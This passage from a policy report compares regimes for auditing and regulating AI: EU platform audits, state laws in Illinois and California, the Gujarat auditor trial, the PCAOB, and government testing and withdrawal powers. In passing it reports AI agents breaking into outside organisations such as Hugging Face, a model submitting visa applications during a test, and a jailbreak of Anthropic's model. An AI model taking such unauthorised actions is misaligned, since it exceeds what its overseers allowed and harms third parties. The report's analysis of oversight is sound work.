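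There is less evidence that audits have led to penalties. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches of transparency duties, but it had opened the investigation in 2023, about a year before the first audits appeared. It has since fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In the first round of audits, AliExpress was one of four services whose auditors gave no opinion on how the service managed systemic risks. Albert leaves open whether FTI's findings have helped the Commission's continuing case against X.

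### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. California and New York already required large frontier developers to publish safety information. Illinois is the first state to also require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The audit duty applies to companies that develop frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the definitions closely follow California's, which define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and update it every year. The framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks from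 models the company uses only internally. The Act also contains rules on access, reporting, keeping records and publishing audit results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The European maximum for that company would be $30 million. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a single level 2 audit would cost about $1 million, so a company that skipped one might pay no more in its first fine than it would have paid for the audit.

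The auditor will check whether the company obeys the Act, much of which requires the company to write a framework and follow it. A company that promises little will find the audit easier to pass. European auditors similarly used platforms' own definitions, but the Illinois framework is public from the start, so critics can attack a weak one before the audit.

A more basic objection is that the Act relies on a profession that hardly exists. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026 and found that no audit of a frontier developer had gone beyond level 1, the lightest of their four levels. If specialists are scarce, companies may hire large accounting firms, which have the staff and procedures but declined to vouch for algorithms in Europe.

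On the other hand, compulsory audits create customers, and without customers few people will train as auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes the European rules as a foundation for an algorithm-auditing industry. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors behind the reports published in the law's first 16 months. But calculating impact ratios takes far less skill than examining a frontier model, and Illinois has allowed about 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits, so the early audits there will probably be light.

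### Which features go with real findings?

| | New York City | European Union | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employers whose tools decide or outweigh other factors, by their own judgement | Services designated by the Commission | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Criteria | Impact ratios by sex and race, with no pass mark | All the Act's duties, some specific and some vague | The Act's duties, including the company's own framework |
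| Auditor's access | Largely undefined; the vendor often holds the model | All relevant data, including on algorithms | Rules set in the Act |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | Audit report and the platform's reply | Rules set in the Act |
| Enforcement | City agency, mainly after complaints; up to $1,500 per violation per day | European Commission; up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |

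Illinois has no results yet, and two laws are too few for a firm conclusion, but people seem to notice missing audits when a public body names the companies covered. KPMG could report that the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published nothing by December 2025. Nobody can compile a similar list for New York, but Illinois's revenue threshold should make it fairly easy to do so there.

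Problems also tended to surface more often when the criteria were specific. New York's ratios are crude, but outsiders could use them to spot low values and arithmetical errors that employers had not pointed out. In Europe, auditors gave negative opinions much more often on prompt notices than on systemic risks. Vague duties can become more specific over time. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most platforms now compare their practices with the guidelines.

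Even with a right to far more data than New York's auditors had, most European auditors gave no assurance about the algorithms. FTI, which audited X, had the same legal powers as the other European auditors and reported more problems. But X may have complied less than other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledges, so we can't tell from this audit how much the choice of auditor mattered. The Comptroller's review in New York is better evidence that the examiner matters, because two teams looked at the same 32 companies and one found at least 17 times as many problems as the other.

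However, companies do not always fix the problems auditors find. In the third round of European audits, which was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

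## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors?

In most of the schemes described so far, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, New York employers hire their bias auditors, and X could replace one European auditor with another.

Suppose the hiring-tool vendor's auditor makes a profit of €10,000 on each yearly audit and expects to keep the vendor as a client for five more years. If the auditor reports that the tool is biased, the vendor may switch auditors, so an honest report could lose the auditor €50,000. A false report pays unless the expected penalty is larger than that. If outsiders catch one false report in fifty, the penalty has to exceed €2.5 million. If a second team rechecks one audit in five and always spots a false report, the penalty only has to exceed €250,000. If the auditor's future work doesn't depend on pleasing the vendor, an honest report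 loses it no money, so even a small penalty will deter a false one.

The vendor can also get the report it wants without anyone lying. Suppose the criteria are so vague that each honest auditor has a 20% chance of passing a particular unsound tool. A vendor that consults three auditors before signing a contract has a 49% chance of finding one who will pass it. With ten auditors, the chance is 89%. It can also narrow the scope of the audit, or keep a bad report private, as some New York employers did.

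### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on this problem comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires its most polluting factories to commission yearly environmental audits, in which private auditors measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

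- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated some of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the measurements were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from their chimneys. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit.

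Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from better incentives rather than better auditors.

The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Most of this modest reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

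The researchers randomly assigned factories to the two systems, so this is strong evidence that the package of changes worked. It is much weaker evidence about any single change, because they were all introduced together. A government that copied only the central fund might not get the same results.

Much of this would carry over to hiring tools. Like a pollution reading, an impact ratio is a number that a second team can measure again, provided the vendor keeps the same version of the tool available. There are also enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful, since 11 had worked on the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

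Frontier AI differs from factory pollution in several ways. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and there is no agreed measure of how dangerous one is, so two honest teams could disagree. The law required Gujarat factories to be audited, whereas a frontier developer can usually turn an auditor away or negotiate the terms, as OpenAI did with METR. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down factories, while honest reports about an AI company might change little if nobody has the power to act on them.

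Repeat checks need not be very expensive. Repeating one in five level 1 audits, at the price Brundage and colleagues estimated, would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 to the cost of each audit. Repeating only selected tests would cost less.

### Arthur Andersen and the PCAOB

The United States took another approach to the auditors of company accounts. Companies still pay them, but a public overseer inspects their work.

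Until 2002 the system relied heavily on auditors' reputations. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. It stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

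The Enron case also shows why an auditor's concern for its reputation is not enough to guarantee a sound audit. Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite having its whole business to lose. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, such as consulting. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who handled the account. They stood to gain the most from keeping Enron happy, even if that put the whole firm's reputation at risk.

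Accounting firms also used to review one another. Around the time of Enron's collapse, Deloitte reviewed Andersen's quality controls and approved them.

In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It registers the auditors of listed companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund it, so it doesn't need to please the auditors it inspects. The same law banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, instead of the company's managers.

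PCAOB inspectors still find many poor audits. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figures for the four largest firms were 26% and 20%. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. A poorly supported opinion can also be correct. But even large, experienced firms that expect inspections often gather too little evidence.

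Auditors can also cheat their overseer. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees, who helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. It then improved its files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

But inspections seem to help. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some worked in countries that refused to admit PCAOB inspectors. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

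### California's two laws

AI auditors have no equivalent of the PCAOB. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that begin to regulate them. One covers a select group of auditors, the independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the other creates a register for a wider group.

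The first law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor that the state has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. Companies, universities and non-profits can apply. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The law sets no date for the first designation, although Stan describes 1 January 2028 as a deadline for certifying IVOs.

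The agency must consider whether an applicant has competent staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies can pay an IVO reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but doesn't stop a company from hiring a more lenient IVO the following year, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

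Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote it, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer still has some reason to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from the developer's system, a court can consider an audit done to the state's standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case. Designating an IVO does not mean that California endorses the systems it examines.

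From 1 January 2029, the second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will bar anyone from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An investigation like METR's into what OpenAI's agents had done would probably fall outside this definition.

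Registered auditors must follow several rules on conflicts of interest:

- They cannot audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie.
- They cannot audit their own work, such as controls they designed for the company.
- They cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had significant responsibility for what the audit covers.
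- The people doing the audit cannot seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part.

An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no such ban.

Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in access. This would help readers avoid mistaking a narrow audit for a broad one, but the auditor has to give the report only to the company, which doesn't have to publish it.

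The law relies on complaints for enforcement. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The law also bars auditors from punishing employees who report them. But it doesn't provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's or repeat tests like those in Gujarat. New York City received two complaints in two years, which suggests that complaints alone will uncover little.

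Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the conflict rules and most of the reporting rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate regulation, but it favours large accounting firms over small specialists.

Registration fees could do the same. The law lets the Government Operations Agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

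### The industry's objection

OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create special rules for California while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). TechNet, another trade group, made a similar argument against an earlier version of SB 813. It pointed to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that companies could face conflicting definitions of best practice, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

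The earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission to write two levels of safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members couldn't have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The legislature then dropped the commission. The final law tells the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies have already done for similar purposes. These changes address much of the objection, though auditors who work in several states may still have to register in each.

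In a letter opposing AB 1405, four industry groups, including TechNet and the Chamber, called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, confidentiality duties and legal responsibility for misconduct before companies had to rely on them. These demands are fair, but they also support creating a register of auditors. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits in California was the lack of rules about who may carry them out. As of July 2026, the state had not enacted a law requiring independent audits of AI systems.

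Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 instructed a state commission on technology and science to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition, whose staff have advised lawmakers on such bills, expects a proposal in early 2027. Licensing could require auditors to prove their competence before starting work, whereas auditors on California's register mainly describe themselves and their methods.

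National licensing would better address the worry about conflicting state rules. Under a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026, a federal centre would license IVOs and discipline bad ones. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of AI companies announced a voluntary safety accord, which six companies signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is "morally binding" but has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of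 the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

Desai welcomes the accord but says it does not define who may carry out the outside assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. This gap matters even though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter requirements for assessors. The firm's interest is, however, a reason to look closely at Desai's proposed remedy, which includes minimum qualifications and independent reviews of assessors' work.

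OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also set deadlines the following January for control standards and board reviews. On this timetable, they would choose their auditors before settling the control standards.

President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could inspect AI auditors' work, as the PCAOB does with financial auditors, but only if it had the staff and the right to see the AI auditors' files.

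| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Random assignment | Central fund | A second team, which repeats some measurements |
| Accounts of US listed companies | Independent directors of the company | The company | PCAOB inspectors |
| California, from 2029 | The company | Usually the company | State agency or accountancy board, after a complaint |
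| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Undefined, according to Desai |

Illinois's law also lets a frontier developer hire its own auditor, who must disclose any conflicts of interest.

### OpenAI, METR and three dismissals

An auditor can depend on a company without taking a fee from it. METR, for example, relied on free use of OpenAI's models for its inquiry at the company. SB 813 requires California's agency to consider whether an IVO avoids "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The agency will have to decide whether free use of the company's models counts as such dependence. An auditor that paid for the models itself would be more independent, but METR's six days of work would have cost about $400,000, which few non-profit organisations could afford.

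Auditors also depend on what the company's employees tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

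The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. A company has good reason to punish real leaks, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to stop unwelcome conversations. In either case, employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably tell auditors less. A contract could reduce this risk by stating what staff may discuss with the auditor and letting them speak without a manager present.

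The law gives such employees limited help. AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees but not the audited company's. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, but it does not include private auditors among those recipients.

### Other ways to fund and assign auditors

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed that governments fund independent evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them. In a pool, all developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. If six companies each needed a level 2 audit every year, at about $1 million apiece, the pool would need at least $6 million a year. It should also cover the auditors' use of AI models, so they don't have to ask the company under audit for free access.

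Pooled funding doesn't solve the problem if developers can still choose among the auditors. An auditor that the pool pays only when a developer selects it still has much the same reason to be lenient. Developers could also use their influence over the pool to cut off a critical auditor's funding. The PCAOB avoids this second problem because the companies that pay its fees don't control its budget.

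An outside body could assign auditors so that developers don't choose their own. In the earlier example, a vendor that could approach three auditors had a 49% chance of finding one who would pass its unsound tool. If the auditor were assigned at random, the chance would fall to 20%. A state could try this now for hiring tools. For frontier models, the body could draw from a short list of auditors with the right skills and security clearance, and developers could object only on specific grounds, such as an auditor's ties to a competitor.

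With only three qualified auditors, however, each would audit the same developer about once every three years. The developer could still reward a lenient auditor with other work between audits, so a system that assigns auditors also needs to ban side contracts.

Industries also tend to resist systems that assign auditors. Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex bonds, but the final law required only a study, and the financial regulator never created an assignment system.

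A clearinghouse would be a single organisation between developers and auditors that collects the fees, assigns the auditors, orders repeat tests and keeps copies of all reports. It could also register every audit before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that a developer could not hide a bad result. But a clearinghouse under the industry's influence could weaken every audit, so it would need outside directors and regular inspections of its own.

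An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, whoever pays for the audit. Cooling-off periods are meant to reduce this risk by making auditors wait before they join a company they have audited. US law makes members of an accounting firm's audit team wait a year before taking certain senior posts at the client, such as chief executive or finance director. California's abandoned 12-month ban would have applied the same idea to AI auditors.

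A year-long ban on auditors taking jobs at AI companies might deter talented researchers from auditing, because the field is small and those companies employ many of the people who know how to examine frontier models. A shorter ban that covered only the companies a person had recently audited would deter fewer people, and the auditor's employer could pay anyone who had to wait.

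## What can regulators do that auditors and certifiers cannot?

A regulator with legal powers can compel a company to hand over evidence, hold every company in a market to the same rules, fine those that break them and order a system off the market. A developer can turn away an auditor, let a certificate lapse or leave a voluntary accord, but it can't opt out of the law. The law can also protect employees who report what their company hides.

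### Legal powers in use

OpenAI chose the period that METR examined in its inquiry. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, can demand information without a company's consent. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer or for giving a misleading answer.

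The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on a Euronews report. An auditor given the same documents could have done little more than report that they were insufficient.

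The law also binds companies that reject voluntary rules. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Both companies still have to meet the AI Act's requirements, though they may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

Fines have a mixed record. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-search service for police. Data protection authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU law applies to it, so the authorities have struggled to collect the money or change what the company does.

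Orders to withdraw a system can work much faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used its export control powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had heard of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that had exposed a few minor software flaws which other public models could also find.

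The German broadcaster DW reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to steps that included looking for security risks and addressing them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable back on 1 July. No auditor could have removed a model that quickly. But most of what outsiders know about the evidence comes from Anthropic, so they can't judge whether the order was justified.

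Italy's data protection authority handled a similar case more openly. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority published its reasons and a list of demands. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

Whistleblowers can tell a regulator what to ask for. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the US financial regulator and Congress thousands of internal pages. In some of them, staff warned that a change to the ranking of posts was rewarding outrage. She then testified in the US Senate and in the British and European parliaments. Her complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors because US law protected people who reported possible securities fraud, while no equivalent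 federal law protected people who only reported a harmful algorithm.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer at the hiring-tool vendor who knew about the five extra points could not have counted on that protection when talking to a private auditor.

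### Four ways to organise oversight

| Design | When the check takes place | If the developer refuses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Before sale | It can't sell the product | Medicines |
| Supervision after release | Mostly while the product is in use | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal | EU rules for general-purpose models |
| State testing by agreement | Mostly before release | No direct penalty | US testing agreements |
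| Regulatory market | When the private regulator decides | It can't operate | No full example in AI |

Regulators can require **approval before release**, so that a developer must show its product is safe before anyone is exposed to it. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. The country had only a small number of cases, most of them from trial samples that doctors had handed out.

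A medicine has a stated use, and a trial can measure its effects on patients, but general-purpose AI models aren't limited to a stated use. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. A weak test can block many safe models. Suppose 2 in 100 models are dangerous, and a test stops 80% of those but also 10% of the safe ones. It would stop about six safe models for every dangerous one. That may be acceptable if the danger is a pandemic, but not if it is a few rude answers.

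The power to approve can also be abused. The James Madison Institute, which opposes White House vetting, argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

Supervision after release gets products to users sooner and lets the regulator learn from real use, but someone may be harmed before the regulator acts. This approach also works badly for models that anyone can download, because an order to the developer doesn't remove the copies people already have.

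Governments can **test AI systems by agreement with developers** without a new law. Their testers can use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that private auditors lack. Developers have reason to cooperate because testing may reveal faults they can fix before release. But a developer can refuse to take part or withdraw later, and the public may never see the results.

In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), law and economics professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose **regulatory markets**. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators and require every company to hire one. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete for business. The government would measure the results and could take away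 the licence of a regulator that misses its targets.

Using private regulators would bring private money and technical talent into regulation, and they could update their rules faster than a legislature. But companies could shop for a lenient regulator, as they can for a lenient auditor, unless the government could identify bad regulators by their results. For hiring tools it probably could, because officials can measure impact ratios themselves.

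Regulators are much harder to judge by results when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose the clients of a careless regulator cause a catastrophe once in 50 years on average, and those of a careful one once in 500. After ten years, the careless regulator would have an 82% chance of a clean record, compared with 98% for the careful one. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

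Bova, Di Stefano and Han used game theory to model a market of private regulators in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warn against paying these regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to how hard the regulators looked. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. California's scheme of voluntary verification organisations borrows the idea of state-approved private checkers but doesn't require companies to hire one.

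### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that "in extreme cases" the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

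A scientific panel helps the AI Office decide which models to examine. The EU appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation.

Developers of the most capable models who sign the safety chapter of the code of practice promise to test those models themselves and to have independent outsiders evaluate them. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched early and properly for qualified evaluators and found none. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, so developers could rely on the second exception quite often.

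Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the summer's break-ins. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model that attacked Hugging Face. But the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and a test in which agents reach another company's servers could arguably count as one. The EU also found out late. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高.

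### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Developers may give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do, and some tests run on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements aim at "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can't make a developer fix the problems it finds.

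In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order on models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that it could not have required licences unless an existing law or a new one from Congress allowed it.

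Ten days later the government forced Fable offline. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. But a White House official has denied that the government approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

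The critics have the stronger argument about what happens in practice. A developer that has seen a competitor's product disappear overnight will hesitate to refuse a request, whatever the order calls it. Whether this is bad for safety is less clear, since someone has to be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic itself agrees that the government should have that power, but wants a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

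The government finished the detailed framework by 1 August and briefed companies on it, but had not published it by mid-October. In a letter released by ARI (2026), 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish it. They accepted that he might need to withhold some parts for security, but argued that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

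The White House has since gone further without a new law. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the White House's AI task force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models. An Anthropic model prompted the instruction by submitting visa applications during a test. But Stan points out that the outside auditors six companies have promised to hire have no deadline for finishing their work.

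Congress could replace these arrangements with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests | Rules for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, even for internal use |
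| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills designed to cover models like the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, because evaluators would test models before the company used them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. It has one Republican supporter, and the other two bills have none.

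A fourth bill, by Senators Schatz and Warner, would create a permanent AI Safety Board with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. That is at most about $91 million a year for one continuing violation, much less than the EU could fine a large company.

### China's registration of chatbots

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

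A 2024 technical standard shows what the assessment involved. The company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers had to approve at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Thresholds like these make a decision easier to predict than the one on Fable.

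But the first category of risk in the standard was content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system. A chatbot could pass by hiding facts from its users. Government approval therefore doesn't show that a system is loyal to the people who use it, since the system may be secretly serving the government.

### Staff, industry, borders and conflicts of interest

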